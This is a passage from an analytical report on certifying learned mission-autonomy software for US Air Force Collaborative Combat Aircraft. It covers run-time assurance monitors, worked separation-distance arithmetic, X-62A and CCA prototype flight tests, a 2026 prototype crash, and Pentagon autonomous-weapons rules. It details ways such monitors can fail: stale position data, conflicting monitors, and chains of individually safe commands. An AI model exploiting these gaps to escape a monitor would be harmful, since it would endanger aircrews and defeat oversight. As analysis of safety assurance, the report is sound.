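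The protection covers only situations that both the monitor and the backup can handle. ASTM writes this as

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

where D_M is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect the danger and D_RF is the set in which a recovery works. Suppose a monitor can track the lead fighter at any altitude, but the escape maneuver needs 2,000 feet of air below the jet. The coverage then stops at 2,000 feet, even though the monitor still works below it. ASTM requires designers to calculate the coverage and to use the system only inside it, so an airworthiness approval would have to set the same bounds.

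ASTM partly supports the advocates of separation. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to verifying the untrusted software during design, and says designers can upgrade that software after approval in a way that will "minimize subsequent modifications" to the approval. Like the Air Force in its similar claim for A-GRA, ASTM doesn't promise that there will be no modifications. It adds that designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for poor design of the untrusted function.

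The standard doesn't bind the US Air Force, but a CCA program could include parts of it in its certification basis, as the kind of tailored standard that Advisory AA-22-02 recommends.

### The F-16's automatic ground-collision system

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The jet rolled into a dive and fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, called for the student to recover, and during the third call the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

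Auto GCAS is a switching system. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery started now and compares that path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffered terrain, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. It returns control once the jet will clear the ground.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s with digital flight controls in the fall of 2014, after more than three decades of research. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that the system had by then saved 13 pilots in 12 jets. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers. The 416th Flight Test Squadron tested the system at Edwards Air Force Base. According to Air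 Force Reserve Command, a pilot from the squadron and a photographer died in 2001 when their jet, which didn't have the system, flew into the ground.

This record is good evidence that a monitor can contain a controller whose inner workings nobody can inspect. ASTM uses a ground-collision system as its worked example, with the pilot as the untrusted function. But Auto GCAS guards a human pilot, and neither it nor its counterpart for midair collisions, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), contains a learned component. The saves therefore show little about how often a learned policy would make a monitor intervene. Auto GCAS rarely has to act because a trained pilot almost never flies at the ground. A policy with a flaw in its formation-keeping might trigger its monitor on every flight.

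The engineers who developed Auto GCAS also ranked its requirements to suit a crewed jet. It must first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. If a part that supports it fails, Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control. In a CCA, this would leave the untrusted policy in control without protection. A monitor for learned software must instead respond to its own failure by taking authority away from the policy and flying the jet somewhere safe by other means.

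Avoiding other aircraft also requires a wider choice of maneuvers than avoiding the ground, because the right escape depends on where the other aircraft is going. The F-16's ground recovery needs only one maneuver, but Auto ACAS evaluates nine.

### How much room does a formation monitor need?

This example is illustrative, and its numbers don't describe a real CCA. Suppose the jet is closing on its lead at speed v. The monitor and flight controls take t seconds to begin the escape, and the jet can then reduce the closing speed at a rate a. The distance it needs is

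d = vt + v²/(2a)

A jet closing at speed v travels a distance vt during the delay t before the escape begins, then another v²/(2a) while acceleration a reduces the closing speed to zero. This example assumes that t is 0.5 seconds and a is 30 meters per second squared, or about 3 g.

| | Closing at 30 m/s | Closing at 60 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the escape begins | 15 m | 30 m |
| Distance while the closing speed falls to zero | 15 m | 60 m |
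| Total with current position data | 30 m | 90 m |
| Extra distance if the data are one second old | 30 m | 60 m |
| Total with one-second-old data | 60 m | 150 m |

Doubling the closing speed triples the distance when the data are current. If the monitor must also keep the jets at least 30 meters apart, every total rises by 30 meters.

A CCA 500 feet from its lead is about 150 meters away. With current data, the monitor could let it close at 60 meters per second briefly and still keep the 30-meter gap. If the data were one second old, the escape alone would use up all 150 meters, so the monitor would have to block that closing speed from the start.

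In a tighter formation, with 60 meters between the jets, the monitor could allow a closing speed of 30 meters per second if the data were current, but only about 17 if the data were a second old. Ordinary formation flying would seldom reach either speed. A jet drifting in at 5 meters per second needs about 3 meters to stop with current data and 8 meters with data a second old. Monitoring a steady formation is therefore practical, but it becomes difficult when the jets maneuver hard.

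The lead may also have turned since it sent its position. Suppose the jets were closing at 30 meters per second when the lead sent its position, and the lead then turned toward the CCA at 3 g. One second later, the jets are 45 meters closer and closing at 60 meters per second. The CCA now needs 135 meters, measured from the reported position, even if the lead stops turning then. A monitor that assumed a steady closing speed would have allowed only 60 meters.

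The 3 g figure is optimistic in some positions. A jet can pull 3 g sideways by banking and turning, but it can't slow down nearly that fast. If the CCA came up directly behind the lead with no room to turn and could slow at only half a g, it would need about 105 meters instead of 30 meters to lose 30 meters per second of speed. The monitor therefore has to account for which escape maneuvers are possible in each position, as well as the distance to the lead.

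### What can a monitor miss?

A monitor enforces only the limits that someone has written down. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues spent about a year adding monitors to research drones at DLR, the German Aerospace Center (*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, 2018). They found that writing the specifications was "extremely difficult and expensive," although it greatly improved their testing and documentation. They also observed that failures in flight often happen because an unforeseen event breaks one of the designers' assumptions rather than because of a coding error.

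Even Auto GCAS's rule against hitting the ground needed many exceptions. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refueling, or when the jet is flying too slowly to pull up. Engineers writing rules for combat formations would have to decide which aircraft the rules cover, when the CCA may come closer than usual, and whether it may ever cross in front of the lead.

New tactics could make those answers obsolete. If engineers wrote the monitor for a CCA that stays beside its lead, a tactic that sends the CCA across the lead's nose would either trigger the monitor constantly or require new limits. The limits belong to flight autonomy, so changing them would bring the update back into airworthiness review. The Air Force can change tactics without changing the flight software only if the tactics stay within the existing limits.

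#### Data about other aircraft

Engineers can check a terrain map before the flight, but a separation monitor depends on a data link or a sensor to locate the lead aircraft, and either can fail or lag. ASTM's input manager would reject a position that jumped two kilometers in a tenth of a second. It might accept a position that was steadily 60 meters wrong, because the readings would be consistent with each other.

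Giving the monitor its own sensor would help. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) discusses this design and cites the objection that the main system will usually have better sensors than its monitor. But if the two share the better sensor, one error can give both false data. That risk matters more as AI agents begin to fly on live sensor data. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported in August that an agent aboard the X-62A test jet had flown 27 intercepts of a live T-38 using data from a sensor pod.

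#### Too many overrides

An overly cautious monitor can make the aircraft useless. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground from many angles and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers decided from the results that an automatic recovery wouldn't annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

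For a formation monitor, position data one second old and a half-second delay in starting the escape would use up the entire 1.5 seconds. Designers could make the monitor act earlier, but it would then interrupt more maneuvers that would have ended safely. In a dogfight, a monitor that enforces the same minimum distance from every aircraft might break off an attack each time the CCA got close to an enemy.

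F-16 pilots can choose a setting for low flying with smaller buffers, which give less protection. Commanders might want a similar wartime setting for the CCA. The airworthiness evidence would have to cover that setting too, because a monitor tested with large buffers might fail with small ones.

#### Safe commands that add up to danger

A monitor that checks only one command at a time can approve a series of commands that are each harmless but together leave the jet with no safe way out. Keeping the jet inside a recoverable set of states prevents this, but only for the hazards that the set accounts for. If it doesn't account for fuel, a CCA could make ten safe detours around traffic and end up unable to reach a runway.

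Separate monitors can also conflict. If a CCA is flying low and another aircraft approaches from above, the collision monitor may command a dive while the ground monitor commands a climb. Hobbs and colleagues describe an integrated system that picks a maneuver to avoid both hazards, but they warn that integration adds a lot of cost and time. Separate monitors are easier to verify and upgrade, though the system then needs a rule for which one takes priority. A jet that avoids the ground first may cross an airspace boundary while doing so.

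The difficulty grows with the number of aircraft. Two CCAs on either side of a gap might both turn into it to avoid other traffic. Each jet's monitor could have correctly checked its own escape maneuver on the assumption that the other jet would fly straight. Approval for one CCA to fly beside one lead aircraft would be weak evidence that four CCAs could fly safely in the same formation.

#### The wrong target

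A monitor can compare distance, speed and altitude with set limits, but no similar number separates an enemy bomber from an airliner. To block an attack on the wrong aircraft, the monitor would have to identify aircraft at least as well as the targeting software does. It might then need its own learned model, which engineers would have to find a way to verify.

Simple limits can still reduce the risk. Flight software could block weapon release outside an approved area or without a person's authorization. But a wrong target inside the approved area would pass the first check, and the second depends on the person noticing the mistake. Run-time assurance also needs a backup that can return the system to safety, and no aircraft maneuver can recall a missile after launch. Unless the missile itself can abort, the protection has to work before launch.

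### How thoroughly must engineers verify each part?

Engineers disagree about whether a good monitor removes the need to certify the software it checks. Civil aviation sorts software into development assurance levels from A, which has the strictest requirements, to E. Designers can sometimes give a complex function a lower level if a simple, well-verified monitor protects against its errors.

Fenn and colleagues, who work for BAE Systems, the University of York and a NASA contractor, accept that there is compelling evidence for run-time assurance in aviation, but argue that current civil practice still requires some assurance of the untrusted function. If the monitor, switch and backup must meet level A, the learned function must meet level C or better. The monitor must also detect all of that function's failures in all operating conditions, and none of those failures may disable the monitor.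 Fenn and colleagues think that isolating the two programs might satisfy the last requirement. They doubt that anyone can yet show that learned software meets level C or that a monitor would detect all its failures.

If they are right, containment achieves much less than its advocates hope. It would lighten the review of the tactical software, but every new version would still need evidence at level C, so a supplier couldn't send a retrained policy to the fleet the next day.

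Defenders reply that this misses the purpose of run-time assurance. ASTM defines the untrusted function as one that has not gone through accepted design assurance, and it sets assurance levels only for the protective parts. Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, because engineers can't yet prove enough about neural networks directly. If the monitor always keeps the aircraft in a recoverable state, it shouldn't matter how badly the policy behaves.

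The defenders have a good answer to the demand that the monitor detect every failure, because ASTM lets it watch the aircraft's motion instead of the policy's output. Any mistake that leads to a collision must first bring the two aircraft closer together, so a monitor with accurate positions can detect the danger without identifying the mistake. The answer is weaker if learned software also estimates the lead aircraft's position. Many of the difficulties that Fenn and colleagues raise concern this kind of perception, where the monitor may have no independent data to check the software's output against.

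Hobbs and colleagues also concede that run-time assurance is not a substitute for having some confidence in the untrusted controller. They give Auto GCAS a reliability of 98%. Suppose a formation monitor stopped 98% of dangerous approaches, and a policy caused one such approach every 100 flight hours. The jet would have a collision about once every 5,000 hours. On the Air Force's risk table, a catastrophic mishap at that rate is a high risk.

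US military practice is also closer to the stricter view, since adding a single monitor doesn't reduce the safety work that MIL-STD-882E requires for software that could cause a catastrophic mishap.

A monitor can still greatly reduce that work. With the same 98% monitor, keeping collisions below one per million flight hours would require the policy to cause no more than one dangerous approach every 20,000 hours. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 hours without a dangerous approach, instead of about three million without a collision. This assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the policy does, which would be wrong if bad position data caused both to fail. Each retrained policy would need its own 60,000 hours, which only a simulator could provide overnight.

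## What have flight tests of learned tactical software shown?

A simulator can test a retrained policy for thousands of flight hours overnight, but the results apply to a real jet only as far as the simulation matches real flight. Flight tests check that match. The best-documented tests of learned tactics used a modified F-16 with pilots aboard who could take control. The CCA prototypes that flew with mission autonomy in 2026 have nobody aboard, and their software suppliers have disclosed far less about how much of the software was trained rather than written by hand.

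### Dogfights in the X-62A

The modified F-16 is the X-62A VISTA, a one-of-a-kind two-seat jet that can mimic the handling of other aircraft. The Air Current reports that the Air Force Test Pilot School had used it for more than two decades to evaluate flight controls before a 2022 upgrade gave it the computing power to run learned models.

The first AI flights came that December. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the jet made 12 test flights in 16 days with software from two programs. Agents from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program, flew close-range dogfights against simulated opponents. The laboratory's own agents fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and long-range missiles. Engineers could switch between the two programs' software in minutes.

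ACE's agents taught themselves to dogfight in "billions" of simulations, program manager Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The simulations at first had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added structural limits before the live flights. Without such limits, training does not penalize a turn that would break the jet, because a simulated airframe fails only if someone has programmed it to.

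*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of "flight-critical software changes" across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the flight control laws overnight and flew the result the next morning. The line count is a poor measure of how much the tactics changed, because retraining changes a model's weights and not its code.

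The label "flight-critical" matters more because the Air Force has applied it to a program whose learned software made tactical decisions. The agents controlled the jet's flight path, and Kohler describes the program as the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems. Advocates of separation can reply that a CCA has flight autonomy between the tactical software and the aircraft's controls, which is the containment argument.

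In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first such in-air tests at dogfighting range. The team began with defensive maneuvers, then flew offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose engagements in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that is the closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second. Hefron declined to say who won because the results are classified.

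### Safety trips and safety pilots

The X-62A team could change the software this quickly because two protections did not depend on the agents. The first is a set of "safety trips," which monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet crosses a limit, the trips disconnect the experimental software and return control to a safety pilot. The Air Force proved the trips in the late 1990s and left them unchanged in the 2022 upgrade. The second protection is the safety pilot, who can also disconnect the software at any time.

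An official from the Air Force Research Laboratory's program credited the trips with speeding up the tests. The team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety issues. This is the best flight evidence for containment, because the trips stayed the same while the agents changed.

The evidence is weaker for an uncrewed jet, because the X-62A's backup was a trained test pilot in the cockpit. A pilot can see the other jet turn unexpectedly and choose an escape that nobody programmed. A CCA would need software to do all of that. In The Debrief, the Test Pilot School's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, said the X-62A's unique safety features had been key to letting the team take "elevated technical risk."

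The officials reported very few problems in these flights. Hefron said the pilots never had to take control from the AI in the flights before the dogfights, and Kohler reports that they never used the safety switch during the dogfights. Valpiani said the agents did not violate the training rules, which set the limits that human pilots observe in practice combat.

None of these statements gives the number of automatic safety trips. A CCA designer would want that number because it indicates how often a learned policy reaches its limits, and therefore how reliable the monitor has to be. No trips in 21 flights would mean the agents had learned to stay well inside the limits, whereas several per flight would mean they depended heavily on the automatic protection.

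The X-62A team checked how the agents behaved around other aircraft, even though it had the trips and two pilots to fall back on. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that, according to the Department of Defense, the team developed new ways to train agents and test their compliance with safety requirements because formal verification methods were not yet available. The requirements covered the flight envelope, collisions with the ground and other aircraft, combat training rules, the zones in which weapons may be used and whether the line of fire was clear. Valpiani had good reason for caution, since F-16s and F/A-18s flown by people had been in dozens of midair collisions over the previous few decades.

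### Longer ranges and real sensors

By September 2026, three years after the 2023 dogfights, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range, and combat beyond visual range was the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force experimental test pilot, the X-62A's tests did not include real-world sensors, uncooperative opponents, contested environments or missions other than air-to-air combat. Lockheed Martin's intercepts of a live T-38 using a sensor pod have begun to address the lack of real-world sensors.

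Lockheed Martin also tested an AI agent for evading missiles on the X-62A. The Aviationist (2026) quotes the company as saying that its engineers tested updates in hours and sent them to the jet in the field. They adjusted the simulation to match the agent's behavior in the air, then used it to improve the agent. This makes each flight more useful, but a simulation adjusted to match past flights may still be wrong about untried maneuvers.

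During an upgrade of the X-62A's mission systems, engineers tested rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within operational limits set by its users, according to the Air Force Test Center. Such limits could include an airspace boundary or a minimum distance from a crewed fighter.

The Air Force's VENOM program, one of two that were to build on ACE, planned to turn operationally configured F-16s into test beds for autonomy. A fleet F-16 is more representative of service than the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind research jet, but it lacks the X-62A's 200 safety trips, so VENOM would need its own way to contain an agent. A search found no published figures for VENOM's AI flights, overrides or failures.

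DARPA's AI Reinforcements program planned to study combat between several agents under partial observability and concept drift. Partial observability means an agent has data on only part of the situation, for instance because an enemy aircraft is outside its radar's view. Concept drift means conditions change after training, as they would if the enemy fielded a new missile.

Longer ranges also change the safety problem. Two jets fighting from 30 miles apart are unlikely to collide, but the agent has to decide from sensor data which distant aircraft are hostile. A safety pilot can see danger approaching in a dogfight, but may have no way to tell that the agent has misidentified an aircraft on radar.

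### Collins and Shield AI on the CCA prototypes

In February 2026, Collins's mission autonomy software, Sidekick, controlled General Atomics' YFQ-42A for more than four hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) quotes General Atomics as saying the jet carried out the ground operator's commands "with high accuracy," but the quoted remarks include no error rate or number of commands. Sidekick was activated from the ground station's console, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026).

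On 24 February a YFQ-44A flew with two mission autonomy programs in one flight. According to Anduril's description, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the jet took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and performed a series of planned test tasks. Anduril then switched to its own software, Lattice, which repeated the tasks before the jet landed. Shield AI reports in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) that Hivemind completed every required test point, including some "initial operational behaviors" and changes to the mission in flight.

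The sequence supports part of the case for separation, because the YFQ-44A could reach the test area before any mission autonomy was active. But Anduril planned the exchange. The test would be harder if the tactical software froze halfway through a hard turn beside another aircraft, because flight autonomy would then have to recover safely from a maneuver it had not started.

General Atomics' older MQ-20 Avenger had already stood in for the new jets. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that a February 2025 trial mainly checked Hivemind and its A-GRA interfaces, and that the MQ-20 achieved its first simulated air-to-air kill in a later trial. The Navy also flew Hivemind on BQM-177A target drones. According to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation procurement command, the first step was to validate the control laws and basic behaviors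 before a mission beyond the remote operator's visual range.

Search's description of the unexpected turn in the fall of 2025 is one of the few published accounts of tactical software making a mistake in a CCA test. The company announcements from February 2026 report only successes, but companies competing for production contracts have little reason to publish mistakes, so some may have gone unreported.

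### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the jet was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company and the Air Force conducted a joint review, and "technical authorities" endorsed a software fix. The company announced the return to flight on 21 May.

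The autopilot is part of flight autonomy, so the fault the review found was in the aircraft maker's layer, not the tactical software. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, Trimble (2026) interviews the company's president, David Alexander, who says its standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties on drones that don't maneuver hard. The CCA has a new autopilot, built for snap turns and high g, which had made only about 43 flights.

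Trimble describes the new design as a nonlinear inversion autopilot. This kind of autopilot starts with the motion it wants and works backward through a mathematical model of the aircraft to find the control movements that will produce it. In the simplest case, the force it needs is

force = mass × acceleration

If the software uses a weight of 9,000 pounds for a 10,000-pound jet, it will command 10% too little force. If it uses the wrong center of gravity, it will miscalculate how strongly each control surface turns the nose. These weights are illustrative, since General Atomics did not publish the size of the error.

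Both sides of the dispute can cite the crash. Advocates of separation can point out that investigators didn't blame tactical software, and that the service handled a flight-layer fault through the slow, careful process it reserves for such faults. A six-week grounding is tolerable for an autopilot but would be unworkable for tactics that change daily.

The crash weakens the containment argument, though, because containment depends on reliable flight software, and a flight software fault caused the crash. Trimble reports that the YFQ-42A's envelope protections have to be programmed into the same new autopilot. The reliability of the company's older drones therefore doesn't carry over to a CCA, and reviewers who rely on its protections to contain a learned policy need evidence from the new design. Nothing in the published explanation suggests that the faulty autopilot was learned, so the crash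 is not evidence about learned behavior.

### Flying with crewed jets and with each other

Over the summer, the prototypes began to fly near crewed fighters. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reported in September that Anduril was still working toward a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed jets operating as a team. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, adds that before that flight both CCA types had flown alongside crewed fighters, but the fighters had not controlled them.

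These flights are relevant to the collision hazard, but they are hard to interpret without knowing which software kept the jets in formation. Flight autonomy could hold a CCA beside an F-35 on a route that engineers had planned, with the tactical software switched off. Such a flight would show that the data links and flight controls worked, but it would provide no evidence about a learned formation policy.

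In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in flight. According to D'Urso, the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives," and the jet's autonomy software carried them out with dynamic maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. Such directives leave more of the flying to the software than an order to hold a heading does. An order such as "defend this area" can lead to many flight paths, and the pilot may not know which one the uncrewed jet will take.

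The Air Force also planned to include its CCAs in Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise. In September, Trevithick (2026) described it in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. A large exercise resembles the crowded airspace of a real strike more closely than a two-jet test does. A search found no published results from the exercise.

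The flight most relevant to formation-keeping took place on 26 October. Shield AI announced that Hivemind flew several CCAs together, as Comoglio (2026) reports in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that Hivemind also carried out tactics against enemy aircraft beyond visual range and describes the multi-ship formation as a first for CCAs.

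In this flight, the tactical software itself flew the jets in formation, which is the function at the center of the dispute. To judge how much the flight reduces the concern about collisions, an engineer would need to know the spacing between the jets, their closing speeds and how many times a monitor or operator intervened. Two jets 200 feet apart have far less room for error than four jets a mile apart, though both are formations.

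The prototypes have also fired missiles. A YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile on 10 July, after earlier flights with inert weapons, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). The YFQ-42A later fired one from its internal bay at a digital target, Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. A successful launch is evidence that the missile leaves the jet cleanly, which is an airworthiness matter, but it is little evidence that the software would have picked the right aircraft to shoot at.

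### How much of Hivemind and Sidekick did engineers train?

Before the X-62A flights, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in simulated dogfighting. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), the proposed designs ranged from rule-based systems to ones learned end to end. The paper describes an entry between the two, which had several learned policies for different parts of a fight and chose among them as the fight went on.

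In a commercial product, engineers could train the part that decides when to attack and hand-code the part that keeps the jets apart, or do the reverse. Both products might be half learned, but only the second would rely directly on a learned function to prevent collisions.

In *Autonomy for the World*, a case study of its work on the X-62A, Shield AI says it developed Hivemind's decision-making agents with reinforcement learning "where appropriate." The wording implies that it used other methods for the rest. The version of Hivemind on the YFQ-44A could have a different mix of methods.

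In its announcements about the CCA, Shield AI writes that Hivemind can reroute around obstacles, respond to unexpected conditions and carry out tactics with other aircraft. This description would fit a mostly rule-based product as well as a mostly learned one, since engineers have written route planners by hand for decades. In March, Shield AI (2026) wrote that platform autonomy, its name for the other layer, keeps the jet "stable, controlled, and airworthy," but this doesn't establish how the company built Hivemind.

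Collins has disclosed less. In its public remarks on the February flight, it mentions nearly a decade of investment, rapid integration and a range of combat-relevant tasks, but not how its engineers produced Sidekick's behavior. The suppliers' public material therefore doesn't show how much of either product on the CCA is learned.

This weakens confident claims on both sides. If Sidekick consists mostly of written rules, its four-hour flight is no evidence that learned tactics are safe. But the objection that nobody can trace its behavior to a requirement would also be much weaker, because reviewers could read the rules. The October flight is an important test of learned behavior near other aircraft if training produced Hivemind's formation-keeping. If engineers wrote it, the flight is still an impressive demonstration, but not of learned behavior.

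The Air Force could resolve much of this without revealing tactics by publishing a list of functions and the method used for each. Crews who fly next to the jets would benefit a good deal from knowing that engineers wrote the separation rules by hand, and that information would be of little use to an adversary.

### From the test range to a squadron

Flight tests are a good way to find differences between the simulator and real flight, and an official from the Air Force Research Laboratory's program called live flights critical for that reason. Real data links drop messages and real engines respond late, so an agent trained in a simulator with fewer of these problems may react badly. Flight tests can also expose faults in the layer that was supposed to be safe, as the YFQ-42A's crash did.

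A clean record over a few flights is weak evidence about rare accidents. Even if pilots never took over in 21 flights with one unchanged agent, the true takeover rate could be as high as about one flight in seven. The X-62A team retrained its agents daily, so even that upper limit doesn't apply to the last version it flew.

Test conditions are also easier than combat. The airspace is reserved, the crews know the plan, and the opponent follows training rules. An enemy pilot who discovered that a CCA always breaks left when threatened from the right would use that to steer it, possibly toward its own formation. Testers would need many flights in which skilled pilots try to trick the software to find such weaknesses before the enemy does.

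There may also be no one who can intervene. The X-62A had a safety pilot on every flight, and ground operators supervised the early CCA tests. Shield AI promotes Hivemind partly because it keeps working when the data link is lost, but then no operator can correct a bad turn, and the only remaining protection would be whatever monitor the jet carries.

Testers can examine that monitor directly, without waiting for the tactical software to make a mistake. They could put a digital aircraft in the CCA's path, much as the Air Force gave the YFQ-42A a digital target, and order the tactical layer to fly straight at it from many angles, with late or false position data. If flight autonomy failed to turn the jet away, there would be no collision, and engineers would have found a fault that might otherwise have killed a pilot.

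## Do weapon reviews and operational testing cover what airworthiness leaves out?

The fourth step in the argument for separation is that other reviews judge targeting and weapons. Several do, and on paper they examine targeting closely. But most of them concern the use of force, so they are much less useful for judging whether a jet will keep clear of its lead aircraft or pull out of a dive in time.

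### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main rule is *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which binds all the services in the Department of Defense. It aims to prevent unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, so a CCA that carried only sensors could fly with the same learned formation policy as an armed one and fall outside the directive.

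An armed CCA must go through software verification and realistic testing against opponents who adapt, whichever acquisition route the program uses. Testers must also analyze unanticipated behavior. Designers must follow MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard, so their hazard analysis should include collisions between friendly jets, even though these aren't engagements.

The department also requires appropriate testing of any change made after initial operational testing, to confirm that the change has not degraded "critical safety features." Testers should use simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible, and they must identify any new operating state, defined as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test office, can then direct further tests of each new or revised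 state.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), any change to the operating state, for example through machine learning, would send the system back through testing. The directive is looser, because the extra tests are "tailored" and depend on DOT&E's direction. Retraining also may not add a state. If the software's states are "hold formation," "attack" and "return," a retrained policy can behave quite differently in formation without changing that list, and programs might differ on whether that counts as a revised state.

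The scope of testing also depends on what a program lists as a critical safety feature. If the list includes a minimum distance from crewed aircraft, testers have to check that the jet keeps that distance after every update. If it includes only the controls on weapon release, an update could pass without anyone testing how the jet flies beside its lead aircraft.

Defenders can point out that the department treats fast updates as a safety measure. Before fielding, testers must show that programmers can change the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. If a CCA turned the wrong way and the fix took a year to approve, every jet would keep the fault until then. This is a good reason to test quickly, though the fix could introduce a new fault.

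### Which weapons need senior approval?

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such systems before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff do so at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and that the design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target.

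Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, don't need this approval. The CCA may well qualify as semi-autonomous. In its account of the July 2026 missile launch from a YFQ-44A, Air Force Materiel Command emphasized that people keep oversight of weapon release. But the exemption requires an operator to select the target, which isn't quite the same as overseeing the release.

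Semi-autonomous software may find, identify and rank targets and decide when to fire, provided that the operator selects the individual targets or specific group to engage. A pilot who tells the CCA to attack a particular flight of four bombers has selected targets, but one who tells it to attack any bomber of a certain model has not. Whether the same software is exempt could therefore depend on which orders it is designed to accept.

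Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior approval, such as supervised systems that intercept missiles in a sudden attack on a crewed aircraft.

A learned policy could thus recommend every target a CCA attacks without having gone through senior review. The program would have to document why the exemption applied, and the testing and legal requirements would remain. Defenders would say that a person still decides whether to attack, which is a good answer if that person has time and independent information to catch a wrong recommendation. It is a weak answer if the only evidence on the screen comes from the software that made the recommendation.

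An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive gives no measure of a substantial difference. Many small retrainings could add up to a substantial difference even if each version closely resembled the last. The rule requires a comparison with the approved system, so a program would detect this only if it kept testing new versions against that system.

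The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent defense laws require the department to notify Congress of such waivers and to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. However, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss publicly which weapons had undergone the review or would have to.

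### The update ordered in 2026

The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The deadline passed in early September, but a search found no published update by early December.

According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the annual review is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. An update confined to that purpose would do little for flight safety. CSIS wants a larger change. It argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition, and that the definition should also cover software that selects targets and directs force. Under that definition, a mission autonomy product could need its own review regardless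 of which jet carried it, and replacing one supplier's product with another's would be hard to treat as a minor change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the existing categories, which people routinely confuse.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that a defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. If the Air Force classifies the CCA as semi-autonomous, those provisions might not apply to it.

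### Legal review

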